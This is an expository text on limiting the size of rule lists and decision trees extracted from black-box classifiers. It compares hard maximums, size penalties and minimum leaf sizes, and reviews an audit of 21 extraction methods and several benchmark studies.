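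### Why the best small model is hard to find

Choosing the best few rules is difficult because each rule's value depends on which others are in the model. Suppose ten applicants should get the prediction "fails" and the limit is two rules. There are three candidate rules, none of which makes any mistakes. Rule A covers applicants 3 to 8, rule B covers 1 to 5, and rule C covers 6 to 10. A greedy method picks A first because it covers the most applicants, but adding B or C then brings the total to only eight. The best choice is B and C, which together cover all ten.

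Trying every pair is feasible with three candidate rules, but with 1,000 candidates and a limit of ten rules, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. Even when no rule makes mistakes, choosing the best set is the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard. The general problem, which allows rules that sometimes contradict the black box, is no easier.

Lakkaraju and Caruana therefore use local search, which starts with the single best rule and deletes or exchanges rules as long as this improves the objective enough. They cite a guarantee that the result scores at least about one fifth of the best possible value. However, this ensures very little about fidelity. Most terms in the objective equal a large constant minus a penalty, and a model with no rules incurs no penalties. If all five weights are equal and there are 100 candidate regions and 100 candidate inner rules, the empty model scores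 more than 99.99% of the maximum. The method's experimental results are better evidence that it works.

Trees are easier in one respect. Suppose there are 20 yes-or-no features and the tree is complete, with a depth of four and no feature repeated on a path. The number of ways to choose its tests is

20 × 19² × 18⁴ × 17⁸ ≈ 5.3 × 10¹⁸.

But once the top test is fixed, the best subtree on one side does not depend on the other side, so a solver can search each side separately. Repeating this at every level leaves 20 × (2 × 19) × (2 × 18) × (2 × 17) = 930,240 tests to evaluate at the bottom, which a computer can do quickly. With numerical features, every threshold is a separate candidate test, and 1,000 candidates would give about eight trillion tests to evaluate at the bottom. Each further level would multiply that by almost 2,000. A limit on leaves complicates the search because the solver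 must also try different ways of dividing the leaves between the two sides.

Solvers can rule out many of these possibilities without evaluating them. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, leading solvers for integer programming (optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers) have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, through better algorithms and hardware. The survey stresses that NP-hard problems can still be solvable in practice. Researchers have used exact methods on a related problem, fitting linear models that use only a limited number of features, with data containing up to 100,000 features.

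Progress on rules has come partly from splitting the problem into steps. Ignatiev and colleagues first list candidate rules, then choose among them by solving a covering problem. They minimise the size of a model that must fit the labels, whereas a hard limit fixes the size and maximises the fit. For trees, McTavish and colleagues collected every near-optimal tree up to depth three on several data sets. But Bastani and colleagues could not get an earlier decision-set learner to run on their diabetes data, which had only 404 training cases but 384 features.

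Exact search is realistic for very small models with a modest number of candidate tests. For larger problems, users depend on greedy growth or local search. Even an exact solution is the best only for the cases the solver received, and a different model might be best for another sample. In extraction, users can reduce this problem by labelling more cases, although that slows the search.

### Selecting rules after extraction

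A user can also apply a limit to an existing model by extracting all the rules the method produces, ranking them, and keeping the best few. This leaves some cases without a rule, so the smaller model usually needs a default class, and the choice of rules should take that default into account. With "repays" as the default, the lender's original model needs only its two rules that predict failure, as in the earlier decision list. If the user kept the two rules for high incomes instead, the model would predict "repays" for every applicant with a low income.

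In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie compared several ways of ranking rules. They trained neural networks on two medical data sets and extracted a tree from each network, which gave 14 rules for breast cancer and 31 for diabetes. One approach removes rules and measures how accuracy changes. Testing each rule, pair and triplet among 14 rules takes 14 + 91 + 364 = 469 experiments. Another approach scores rules by the importance of the features they contain. A third uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and measure how much a rule adds on average to all combinations of the other rules.

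| | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 14 rules, 89% | 31 rules, 72% |
| After removing harmful rules | 11 rules, 92% | 28 rules, 73% |
| Chosen by feature importance and testing | 5 rules, 90% | 11 rules, 66% |
| Chosen by Shapley value | 4 rules, 92% | 8 rules, 73% |

The percentages are accuracies. Eight well-chosen rules for diabetes were more accurate than 11 chosen by feature importance, so how the rules were chosen mattered more than having three extra. The results also suggest that many of the extracted rules were unnecessary for accuracy. But Alsowail and colleagues do not give the fidelity of the four and eight rules, so it is unclear how much of the networks' behaviour the rules capture.

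Ranking by Shapley value does not always find the best set of a given size. Suppose two rules from different trees cover the same ten cases, and a third covers four others. The first two share the credit for their ten cases, so each has a Shapley value of 5, and the third has a value of 4. Keeping the top two rules covers only ten cases, while keeping one of them and the third rule would cover 14.

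Some methods select rules by quality and set no maximum. *An Interpretable Rule Creation Method for Black-Box Models based on Surrogate Trees* (Parrón Verdasco and García-Cuesta, 2024) describes one such method, SRules, which keeps rules that are precise enough, cover enough cases and pass a test of statistical significance. Its models had an average of 10.8 rules with a standard deviation of 14.7, so some must have been several times larger than the average. Stricter thresholds would reduce the number of rules, but the user can't know by how much before running the method.

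### How researchers chose the maximum

A hard limit needs a number, and the studies above give very different reasons for theirs.

| Study | Maximum | Leaves or rules allowed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craven and Shavlik | 15 tests | 16 | Size of a complete tree of depth four |
| Bastani and colleagues | 31 nodes, or 7 for some examples | 16 or 4 | None given |
| Ozaki and colleagues | 3, 6, 10 or 18 tests | 4, 7, 11 or 19 | A theorem about learning, and the number of queries |
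| Cavalcante and Rocha | Depth of 12 | 4,096 | Short rules, and the same limit for both methods |
| Alsowail and colleagues | 4 and 8 rules | 4 and 8 | A sharp drop in Shapley values for the 4, none given for the 8 |
| Lakkaraju and Caruana | Left to the user | Varies | Depends on the application |

None of these numbers comes from a test of how many rules people can use. The 31 nodes and the 15 tests both describe a complete tree of depth four, and maximums of 8 and 32 leaves correspond to depths of three and five. Such numbers are natural in software, but there is no reason to expect human ability to change at a power of two. The drop in Shapley values is not a strong reason for four rules either, because Alsowail and colleagues describe one dominant rule and many with values near zero, which does not explain why the cut-off should come after the fourth.

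An arbitrary limit is acceptable for comparing methods, as long as they all have the same one. It is harder to defend when someone will rely on the model to inspect a black box. Bastani and colleagues tested a 31-node tree with 46 graduate students who knew machine learning, but they compared it with a rule list, not with larger or smaller trees, so the result cannot show whether 31 nodes was a good choice.

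Their examples show that the right maximum depends on what the reader is looking for. In one, a random forest predicted whether breast cancer would return within 24 months, and they deliberately gave it an invalid feature, the time until the cancer returned. Trees with only seven nodes were enough to reveal the mistake, because the feature appeared in all ten trees they extracted. In another, they checked whether forests predicting students' grades depended on gender. Gender appeared in seven of ten trees, but only at the fourth or fifth level. A seven-node tree has three tests and cannot reach that deep, so an auditor using that limit would have found no mention of gender.

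For this reason, it makes sense to let the user choose the limit, as Trepan and BETA do, but users have little to guide them. Best-first growth helps somewhat because a single run produces a tree of every size up to the limit. A user can read the tree with four leaves, see what the fifth and sixth add, and continue as long as the additions seem worth reading.

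## Soft limits: penalties, pruning and minimum leaf sizes

A soft limit discourages an extraction method from returning a large model but sets no maximum. The most direct kind adds a penalty for size, so that the method looks for the model *R* with the lowest total of

error(*R*) + λ × size(*R*).

In extraction, the error is the share of cases on which *R* disagrees with the black box, and the size is usually the number of rules or leaves. The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, explain that with λ = 0.01, an additional rule is penalized as much as misclassifying 1% of the data. At that setting, a rule is worth keeping only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point.

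The standard tree learner CART applies such a penalty through cost-complexity pruning. It grows a large tree, then removes lower splits and keeps the version with the lowest total. In the earlier example, a tree with six leaves exactly reproduced the black box's labels for 1,000 applicants. The table shows the fewest disagreements that a pruned version of that tree can have at each size, and the total for three values of λ.

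| Leaves | Disagreements | Total, λ = 0.005 | Total, λ = 0.015 | Total, λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 0.265 | 0.275 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 160 | 0.170 | 0.190 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.115 | 0.145 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.18 |

The total is lowest at six leaves for the smallest λ, five for the next and four for the largest. No value of λ selects three leaves. The test of years in the job removes 60 disagreements and the test of missed payments below it removes 70, so any λ low enough to justify the first test also justifies the second.

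### When a penalty implies a maximum

A penalty can guarantee a maximum size even though nobody has set one. Suppose there are two classes, and consider a decision list with no rules, only a default class. If the default is the more common class, this empty list is wrong on at most half the cases. It has no rules to pay for, so its total is at most 1/2. The best list, with *K* rules, cannot have a higher total than the empty one, and its error cannot be negative, so

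λ*K* ≤ error + λ*K* ≤ 1/2, which gives *K* ≤ 1/(2λ).

Angelino and colleagues use this bound in CORELS, a program that finds the best list and proves that no other list has a lower total. The maximum is 50 rules for λ = 0.01 and 100 for λ = 0.005. With more than two classes, the empty list may be wrong more often, but the maximum is still below 1/λ.

The bound tightens as the program finds better lists, because the best list cannot have more rules than the lowest total so far divided by λ. In the lender's example, the black box predicts failure for 260 of the 1,000 applicants, so the empty list has a total of 0.26. With λ = 0.01, the maximum is then 26 rules. A list with one rule for each of the three groups that the black box predicts will fail matches every label, so its total is 0.03 and the maximum falls to three.

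*Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019) gives the same bound of 1/(2λ) on the number of leaves in the best tree. The bound is one higher if the penalty also applies to the leaf of a single-leaf tree. The version based on the lowest total found so far also appears in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) and, for trees that predict numbers, in *Optimal Sparse Regression Trees* (2022). This version matters more for trees that predict numbers, because the error of the simplest model can then be one half or more.

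These guarantees apply to the model with the lowest total, which greedy learners such as CART and C4.5 do not search for. Hu and colleagues note that after a poor split near the top of the tree, such a learner may add many extra splits to compensate. The tree can exceed 1/(2λ) leaves unless the learner also weighs the error against the penalty per leaf, either while growing the tree or when pruning it.

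A greedy learner that rejects any split that removes less than λ of error stays within the bound but may stop too early. Suppose λ is 0.062 in the lender's example. After the income test, the test of years in the job would remove only 0.060 of error, so the learner stops at two leaves with a total of 0.284, although four leaves would have given 0.278. When a split removes less than λ, Hu and colleagues' program avoids this mistake by splitting at least one of the new leaves before ruling the branch out.

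Even where the guarantee holds, 50 rules may be too many. That is five times the size of the largest decision set that Lage and colleagues tested on people. The best list is often much shorter than the maximum. On the COMPAS data, CORELS returned three or four rules with λ = 0.005, when the bound allowed 100. But to guarantee at most ten rules, a user has to set λ to 0.05, which also rules out any rule that decides less than 5% of cases. Deleting a rule lowers the penalty by λ and adds at most as much error as the share of cases the rule decided, so every rule in the best list must decide at least a share λ of the cases. An auditor would therefore never see a rule that the black box applies to 3% of applicants, even if the list had only two of the ten rules allowed.

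The size can also jump when λ barely changes. In the earlier complaints example, each of 150 words added 0.2 percentage points of fidelity. With λ = 0.0019 the best list has all 150 rules, and with λ = 0.0021 it has none.

### Penalties that weaken as data grows

In CORELS and in Hu and colleagues' trees, the error is a share of the cases, so a given λ is equally strict with 400 cases and with 100,000. Some other methods penalize each rule by a fixed number of errors, and this penalty weakens as the data grows. Suppose the penalty is 20 errors and a rule would correct 0.1% of cases. The method rejects the rule with 400 cases, where it corrects 0.4 of a case on average, but accepts it with 100,000, where it corrects 100. A penalty of *c* errors with *n* cases is equivalent to λ = *c*/*n*, so the maximum of 1/(2λ) becomes *n*/(2*c*), which in this example is 10 rules with 400 cases and 2,500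 with 100,000.

Criteria based on description length behave this way. RIPPER, a rule learner that William Cohen published in 1995, uses one to decide when to stop adding rules. The criterion is the length in bits of the shortest message that would give the labels to someone who already has the features. The message states the rules and then lists their exceptions. If there are 100 possible conditions, choosing one takes about 6.6 bits, so a rule with three conditions takes about 20 bits however many cases there are. If the rules so far are wrong on 5% of cases, correcting one exception saves about 4.3 bits, so the new rule shortens the message once it corrects five exceptions. A rule that corrects 0.1% of cases reaches that point at about 4,700 cases. The coding varies from method to method, but the number of bits needed to state a rule grows slowly or not at all with the data, whereas the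 number it saves grows in proportion to the data.

This is reasonable statistically. A pattern that accounts for 100 errors is much less likely to be an accident than one that accounts for a single error. More data can therefore justify more rules, but it does not increase the number of rules a person can read.

The problem is worse in extraction, where labelled cases are practically unlimited. A staircase of *k* steps imitates the network with a diagonal boundary using 2*k* leaves, with a disagreement of 1/(4*k*). Adding a penalty of λ per leaf gives a total of 1/(4*k*) + 2λ*k*, which is lowest when *k* is close to 1/√(8λ). The table gives the number of leaves in the best staircase for a λ of 0.01 and for a fixed penalty of 20 errors per leaf.

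| Labelled cases | Leaves, λ = 0.01 | Leaves, 20 errors per leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 8 | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 8 | 500 |

With λ fixed, the tree keeps eight leaves and a fidelity of about 94%, no matter how many cases the user generates. If the user applies the fixed penalty instead of a fixed λ, the tree extracted from the same network is slightly smaller with 1,000 cases and too large to read with ten million.

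Stopping rules based on statistical significance also weaken as the sample grows. CTree, as Mairhöfer and colleagues describe it, stops splitting a leaf when no feature has a significant association with the black box's predictions, after correcting for the number of features tested. The usual test statistic for two yes-or-no variables is *n* times their squared correlation. For a correlation of 0.02, the statistic is 0.16 with 400 cases and 40 with 100,000. The threshold for a single test at the 5% level is about 3.8. A large enough sample therefore makes almost any real association significant, including many too weak to matter to a reader.

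### Penalties on weights

RuleFit is a method for building a model from the rules in an ensemble of trees. In Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, it works as follows:

1. Grow several hundred small trees. Every node below the top gives a rule, so a tree with six leaves gives ten rules, and 500 such trees give 5,000.
2. Assign a weight to each rule. To make a prediction, add up the weights of the rules that apply, plus a constant.
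3. Choose the weights that minimise the total loss over all cases plus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This penalty is called the LASSO.

The LASSO removes rules because it penalizes each weight in proportion to its absolute value, at a rate set by λ. A weight stays at exactly zero unless moving it reduces the loss faster than it increases the penalty, and a rule with zero weight drops out of the model. A penalty on squared weights would not do this, because it barely increases when a weight first moves away from zero.

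The LASSO penalizes the size of the weights, not the number of rules. Two rules with weights of 0.1 incur the same penalty as one rule with a weight of 0.2. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* similarly argues that, in another kind of model, the penalty gives only weak and indirect control over how many features remain. In RuleFit, the penalty also works against rules that cover few cases. To have the same overall influence by Friedman and Popescu's measure, a rule that covers 1% of cases needs a weight about five times as large as one that covers half of them, so its penalty is also about five times as large.

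Friedman and Popescu choose the λ that gives the best estimated accuracy on new data, without considering how many rules a person can read. They report that about 10% of the rules typically keep a non-zero weight, which would leave about 500 of 5,000 candidates. Their formula also sums the loss over all cases, so the penalty from a fixed λ has less effect as the data grows.

Users can choose a stronger penalty with little loss of accuracy. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles to Psychological Research Data* (2019) describes the one-standard-error rule, which selects the simplest model that performs comparably to the best one. It cites a study in which this rule produced simpler models that predicted as well or better. The user still does not know in advance how many rules the model will contain.

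### Priors and weighted goals

Bayesian rule lists, which Letham and colleagues introduced in 2015, favour short lists through a prior, the probability assigned to each list before any data are used. In a later version that Angelino and colleagues tested, the default prior is centred on nine rules. Under a Poisson distribution with a mean of nine, a list of 30 rules is nearly seven million times less probable than a list of nine.

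The data can easily outweigh this prior. The method multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability that the list gives to the observed labels. Suppose the longer list fits only slightly better, raising the logarithm of the likelihood by 0.001 per case. With 400 cases, its likelihood is about 1.5 times that of the shorter list, which is far too little to overcome the prior. The better fit overcomes the prior at about 16,000 cases, and by 100,000 the prior hardly matters.

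Interpretable decision sets, a forerunner of BETA, also treat a small number of rules as one of several weighted goals, so how much each rule counts against a model depends on all the weights together.

### Training the black box to suit a small tree

All these methods penalise the extracted model. In Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, the penalty applies to the black box, so that a network learns to make predictions that a small tree can imitate. During training, the method repeats these steps:

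1. Fit a tree to the network's current predictions, with at least five cases in each leaf, and prune it.
2. Compute the average number of tests on the path that a training case takes through the tree.
3. Add λ times that average to the network's loss, and adjust the network to reduce the sum.

Step 3 depends on how a small change in the network's weights would affect the path length, but fitting a tree does not provide that information. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, smaller network to estimate the path length from the weights.

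They tested the method on medical records and speech recordings. The final trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases, depending on the task. A sepsis specialist read two of the trees and found one sensible. The specialist noticed that the other predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure and low mortality for some with it.

Wu and colleagues considered penalising the number of nodes but decided against it, because that could penalise an accurate tree with short paths for most cases and complicated logic for a few outliers. As a result, their method does not limit the number of rules. For example, a tree's first test might send 90% of cases straight to a leaf and the other 10% into a complete subtree of depth ten. The average path would have 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 tests, the same as in the lender's original four-leaf tree, but the tree would have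 1,025 leaves. Penalising average path length suits someone who wants to follow one prediction, but only if 25 tests are acceptable, since Wu and colleagues describe trees with average paths of up to that length as small enough to simulate by hand.

A follow-up, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), uses a fixed accuracy setting to ensure that the path length is measured on a tree that imitates the network well. Neither version helps an auditor who receives a finished black box, because the penalty has to be applied during training.

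### Minimum leaf sizes and frequency thresholds

Some settings, such as a minimum leaf size, limit a tree's size indirectly. If every leaf must contain at least 10% of the cases, the tree can have at most ten leaves, because each case ends up in exactly one leaf. A minimum share *m* allows at most 1/*m* leaves. This limit also holds for greedy learners, so it is a more dependable guarantee than 1/(2λ).

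A minimum number of cases per leaf is a much weaker limit. Wu and colleagues' trees require at least five cases per leaf, which allows up to 200 leaves with 1,000 cases and 20,000 leaves with 100,000. As with a fixed penalty per rule, generating more data relaxes the limit.

The guarantee also disappears when rules can overlap. Suppose there are 20 independent yes-or-no features, each true for half the cases. A rule with three conditions then covers one case in eight, which is above a minimum of 10%. There are 1,140 ways to choose three features and eight combinations of answers for each, so 9,120 such rules meet the minimum. The guarantee returns in a decision list if each rule must cover at least 10% of all cases, counting only those that no earlier rule covers.

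A minimum leaf share does not depend on error. It rules out the leaf for the lender's 10 applicants with large debts, only 1% of the total, but allows a split between two large leaves that predict the same class. A penalty would remove that split, because the split adds λ to the penalty without reducing error.

SIRUS, the method of Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, selects rules by how often they recur in a random forest. The reasoning is that a rule found in many trees, each grown from a different sample of the data, represents a strong pattern. The method has five steps:

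1. Grow a forest in which tests can use only a few thresholds per feature, typically those that divide the cases into ten equal groups. Without this restriction, two trees would almost never contain exactly the same rule.
2. Turn every node below the top of every tree into a rule. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (2020), which extends the method to predicting numbers, puts the typical yield at about 10,000 rules.
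3. Keep the rules that occur in more than a share *p*₀ of the trees.
4. Delete any rule that more frequent rules make redundant.
5. Average the outputs of the remaining rules to make a prediction.

The threshold implies a loose maximum on the number of rules. A tree of depth two has six nodes below the top, so the frequencies of all the rules add up to at most six, and fewer than 6/*p*₀ rules can exceed the threshold. Bénard and colleagues used a threshold of 0.04 on data from a semiconductor factory. With trees of depth two, this would allow up to 149 rules, but the final model had six. Bénard and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, each rule's frequency approaches a fixed value as the data grows, so the selected list settles down and more data does not steadily weaken the threshold.

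They also use a hard limit, in addition to the threshold, to keep models readable. When they tune *p*₀, they consider only values that give between 1 and 25 rules, because they regard a larger set as "not readable anymore", though they acknowledge that 25 is arbitrary. They then choose the smallest set whose error is within two standard deviations of the lowest.

### The case for soft limits

The main argument for a soft limit is that it adds rules only where they are useful. A method that maximises fidelity with up to 16 leaves will use the sixteenth even if it corrects only one case. With a penalty, a more complicated black box produces a longer model, and nobody has to guess the right size beforehand.

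Hu and colleagues found an example of wasted leaves when they compared their trees with those of BinOCT, which looks for the best complete tree of a chosen depth. On the artificial data set Monk1, BinOCT's tree contained two useless splits and was 91% accurate, while the penalised tree was 100% accurate. This is evidence more against fixing a tree's shape than against limiting its leaves, because an exact method with a leaf limit and no fixed shape could have found the better tree too.

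The model with the lowest sum of error and penalty is always the most faithful one of its size, because a model with lower error and no more rules would have a lower sum. But the user gives up control over that size. The settings are hard to translate into a number of rules, and they do not share a unit. CORELS uses values such as 0.01, which is a share of the cases. The default for C4.5 is 0.25, a confidence level for estimating the errors of a branch, and Wu and colleagues used a λ of 2,000 for the sepsis trees. In SIRUS, the number of rules falls as the threshold rises, but so unevenly that Bénard and colleagues plot their results against the number of rules instead.

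Users can try several settings and keep a model of suitable size, though some sizes may be unreachable, like the three-leaf tree in the lender's example. They can also combine a penalty with a maximum, as BETA does. With λ = 0.01 and a maximum of 15 rules, an exact method returns fewer than 15 whenever the remaining candidates, alone or together, would reduce error by less than one percentage point per rule. If the black box is so complicated that more rules would be worth the penalty, the maximum still limits the model to 15.

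## What happened when limits were soft or missing

A soft or missing limit can cause two problems. The extracted model may grow too large for its users to inspect. And when researchers compare methods without controlling for size, one method may win only because its models are larger. These problems do not always occur together. Two trees with 200 leaves each can be compared fairly, although neither is easy to read.

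### An audit of 21 extraction methods

*Pedagogical Rule Extraction for Learning Interpretable Models* (Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm, 2021) gives evidence on how often researchers left model size uncontrolled. It is the final version of the paper that set out the common algorithm for pedagogical extraction. It lists 21 pedagogical methods published between 1994 and 2021 and checks the experiments in each paper against six requirements, including that they restrict the complexity of the extracted model.

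| How the experiments treated the size of the extracted model | Methods |
|---|---|
| Restricted it | 6 |
| Did not restrict it | 9 |
| Matched it to a baseline model whose size was uncontrolled | 2 |
| Restricted it so loosely that models could have over 100 rules | 2 |
| No information | 2 |

Six methods met the requirement, including Trepan and the 2017 method of Bastani and colleagues, which both have hard limits. Thirteen methods failed it. The number of failures might be 15, because the paper's text describes two methods from 2009, GPDT and RF2TREE, as not restricting complexity, while its table gives no information on them.

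Fei Chen's 2004 doctoral thesis, which extracted rules from support vector machines (classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin), had one of the two loose restrictions. Arzamasov and colleagues cite it as their example of models with hundreds of rules, so its limit was too weak to keep the models readable.

ANN-DT (1999) and ALPA (2015) were the two methods that matched the size of the extracted model to that of a baseline, a white-box model learned directly from the data. This prevents the extracted model from beating the baseline just by being larger, but if the baseline has 200 leaves, the extracted model can have about 200 too.

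Extracted models can also be several times larger than directly learned ones without reaching hundreds of rules. CMM, a method from 1997, extracts rules from an ensemble of rule models. On 26 data sets, its rule sets were typically two to six times as complex as those the same learner produced from the original data, and they kept an average of 60% of the ensemble's advantage in accuracy. If complexity is roughly proportional to the number of rules, CMM would typically produce 30 to 90 rules where the learner alone produced 15.

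Five papers in the audit reported that extraction produced a more accurate model than learning directly from the data: those on CMM, GPDT, RF2TREE, ALPA and REDS. Only REDS also clearly restricted size, and its purpose is narrower than that of the others. It searches for single rules that pick out a group of cases with a high share of one class, and its data came from computer simulations, where the distribution of the inputs is known.

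The audit contains almost no evidence that extraction improves the accuracy of a classifier small enough to read. Craven and Shavlik's Trepan trees are a partial exception, since they had at most 15 tests and were more accurate than C4.5's, but the audit has no entry for Trepan on this point.

Only three of the 21 papers compared their method with an earlier extraction method. The earlier method was Trepan in each case, and none of the three papers met the size requirement. Trepan limits the number of tests in its trees, so a method that beat it might have done so by using more rules.

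### Repeating the experiment with a size limit

Arzamasov and colleagues then tested whether the gains in accuracy remain when size is controlled. They used 30 public data sets with two classes and numerical features. From each, they drew 100 or 400 training cases and ran the common algorithm with either a random forest or boosted trees (an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones) as the black box. Most generators brought the total to 100,000 cases. They compared the extracted tree's accuracy on other cases with that of a baseline tree fitted only to the original training cases.

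They repeated this for 25 different splits of each data set, so each comparison involved up to 750 pairs of trees. They also used three versions of the tree learner:

- The unrestricted version could split any node with more than ten cases.
- The limited version could have at most eight leaves.
- The tuned version chose a maximum between 2 and 128 leaves by cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest. The extracted tree could not have more leaves than the tuned baseline.

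The unrestricted version has only a very weak soft limit. It splits only nodes with more than ten cases, so a tree can have up to 391 leaves with 400 cases and up to 99,991 with 100,000. Actual trees would usually be much smaller, but the extracted tree could grow far larger than the baseline.

Almost all the generators made the unrestricted tree more accurate. But with 400 training cases, six of them tended to produce trees that were less accurate than the baseline when the number of leaves was limited or tuned. Five of the six came from earlier work on extraction:

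- drawing each feature evenly between its lowest and highest value
- drawing each feature from its own bell-shaped distribution
- drawing each feature from a more flexible estimate of its distribution, as Trepan does
- drawing cases from the regions that an ensemble's rules define, as CMM does
- drawing cases near the black box's decision boundary, as ALPA does

The sixth, ADASYN, was originally a method for creating more cases of a rare class.

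Arzamasov and colleagues give two reasons for the change. One is that controlling the number of leaves improves the baseline. A tree that grows freely on 400 cases fits accidental patterns in the sample, so almost anything that smooths out those patterns will improve it. Artificial cases can do this, but so can a limit of eight leaves. The following accuracies are invented to show the effect:

| | Unrestricted tree | At most eight leaves |
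|---|---|---|
| Original cases only | 74% | 79% |
| With artificial cases | 78% | 78% |

The trees fitted with artificial cases are equally accurate in both columns. But the generator seems to raise accuracy by four percentage points in one comparison and lower it by one point in the other, because the baselines differ.

The other reason is that some generators can improve a model only if it has many rules. The paper does not explain why, but unrealistic cases are a likely cause. Suppose 95% of the lender's applicants earn less than 100,000 and the highest income is 1,000,000. A generator that draws incomes evenly between zero and the maximum puts only about 10% of its artificial applicants below 100,000. A tree with eight leaves may use most of them to describe the black box's predictions for incomes that few real applicants have. An unrestricted tree can describe those predictions and still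 learn from the roughly 10,000 artificial applicants who earn less than 100,000.

Another result fits this explanation. Arzamasov and colleagues also tried adding real cases, labeled with the black box's predictions, instead of generated ones. The resulting models tended to be more accurate than those fitted with artificial cases from one of the best generators, even though there were never more than 10,000 cases in total. When a tree has few leaves, realistic cases seem to matter more than a large number of them.

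Four generators, all of which create new cases close to existing ones, improved both the limited and the tuned trees with almost no change in the number of leaves. With one of them, kernel density estimation, the eight-leaf tree was more accurate than its baseline in 527 to 578 of about 750 comparisons, depending on the black box and the number of training cases. Across the limited and tuned trees, this generator recovered 17% to 41% of the difference in accuracy between the baseline and the black box.

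Of these four generators, only ANN-DT's had appeared in earlier work on extraction. The original paper found a gain in accuracy on only one of its three data sets, so a small experiment made a useful generator look unpromising.

### Claims made without a size limit

Four papers in the audit reported better accuracy without clearly meeting the size requirement. Three of them, on CMM, RF2TREE and ALPA, used generators similar to ones that tended to do worse than the baseline with 400 cases. Arzamasov and colleagues conclude that most generators proposed for extraction do not, on average, make a white-box model more accurate when its interpretability is controlled.

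This weakens the earlier claims without refuting them. The new experiment used its own versions of the generators and different black boxes. RF2TREE was also designed for extremely small data sets, and the clearest failures occurred with 400 training cases, not 100. The earlier trees may really have been more accurate than their baselines, but it is doubtful whether the gain would remain in a tree that a person could read, or against a baseline that someone had tried to improve.

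Matching the extracted model's size to that of an unrestricted baseline solves only part of this problem. The extracted model can't then win through size alone, but the baseline may still be overfitted and easy to beat. Of the 21 earlier papers, only the one on REDS used a tuned baseline.

The same six generators also tended to fail with the tuned trees, whose maximum could be anything up to 128 leaves. This is some evidence that they didn't fail only because the eight-leaf limit was too small. But the extracted tree still had to stay within the number of leaves that suited the baseline, which had only 100 or 400 cases to learn from. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether artificial cases help at a given size, but it doesn't establish how much accuracy a reader could gain by accepting a somewhat larger tree.

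The baseline rule lists were too small. With 100 or 400 cases, the learners IREP and RIPPER found only a few rules, and these were inaccurate. To get more rules, Arzamasov and colleagues copied the training cases until there were about as many as in the data with artificial cases. Copies contain no new information, so any extra rules came from the learners counting repeated cases as additional evidence. The same weakness makes some soft limits less strict as data grows.

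With this stronger baseline and a maximum of eight rules, the four generators that had improved the trees also improved the rule lists. Without the copies, some of the generators' advantage would have come from having more rules.

### One restriction applied to 12 methods

Mairhöfer and colleagues tried to avoid such problems by restricting every method similarly. They compared 12 methods for interpreting random forests, using 11 kinds of simulated data, each generated 100 times, and 67 public data sets. Eight of the simulated kinds and 28 of the public data sets required predicting a number instead of a class.

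The main restriction required each leaf to contain at least 10% of the training cases, which limits a tree to ten leaves and therefore nine splits. For two methods without such a setting, the researchers capped the total number of conditions in the rules at about nine. They then counted the "decisions" in each model, meaning splits in a tree, conditions in a set of rules, or coefficients in a linear formula. The table gives the results for simulations in which the models predicted a number.

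| Method | Form of the model | Restriction | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | New tree built to resemble the forest's trees | 10% of cases per leaf | 3 to 4 |
| OC-CART, CTree, MOB | Tree fitted to the forest's predictions | 10% of cases per leaf | Generally below 10 |
| SLIM | Tree with a linear formula in each leaf | 10% of cases per leaf | Generally below 10 |
| GUIDE | Tree with a linear formula in each leaf | 10% of cases per leaf | Often 0 |
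| inTrees, RuleFit | Rules | About nine conditions | Generally below 10 |
| SIRUS | Weighted rules | Ten rules from trees of depth two | About 14 to 15 |
| Linear model | One linear formula | None on size, but adds features one at a time | Medians up to 77 |
| Node Harvest | Overlapping weighted rules | 10% of cases per rule | Medians up to 103 |
| MRT | One tree taken from the forest | None | Up to 671 |

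In the simulations that predicted a class, ART needed two to five decisions and MRT between 25 and 76.

The 10% minimum kept most trees small, but it could not cap the number of rules in Node Harvest, because those rules overlap. ART's trees stayed small because of its own stopping criterion. ART adds the split that makes its tree most similar to the forest's trees and stops when further splits no longer help enough, which usually happened well before it reached nine splits.

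Even where the limit did bind, it was stricter for some methods than for others. A tree with nine splits has ten leaves, which become ten rules with at least 34 conditions in total. With a budget of nine conditions, inTrees could have only three rules of three conditions each. This may be one reason inTrees and RuleFit were the least accurate methods overall in the simulations with a numeric outcome. But having few conditions cannot have been a handicap everywhere, since inTrees agreed with the forest better on average than any other method on the public classification data sets.

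### The tree with 671 splits

MRT ("most representative tree") measures how much the trees in a forest differ in the features they test and where they test them, then selects the tree with the smallest average distance to the others. It does not prune this tree, so the tree's size depends on how the forest was grown. Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that users cannot limit the size directly without changing the algorithm or the forest. If someone has to explain an existing forest, changing it would mean explaining a different black box.

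The paper gives the forest's minimum node size as 10% of the training cases, which appears to contradict MRT's results. The tree with 671 splits came from a simulation with 5,000 training cases, so the minimum would have been 500 cases, but its 672 leaves contained only about seven cases each on average.

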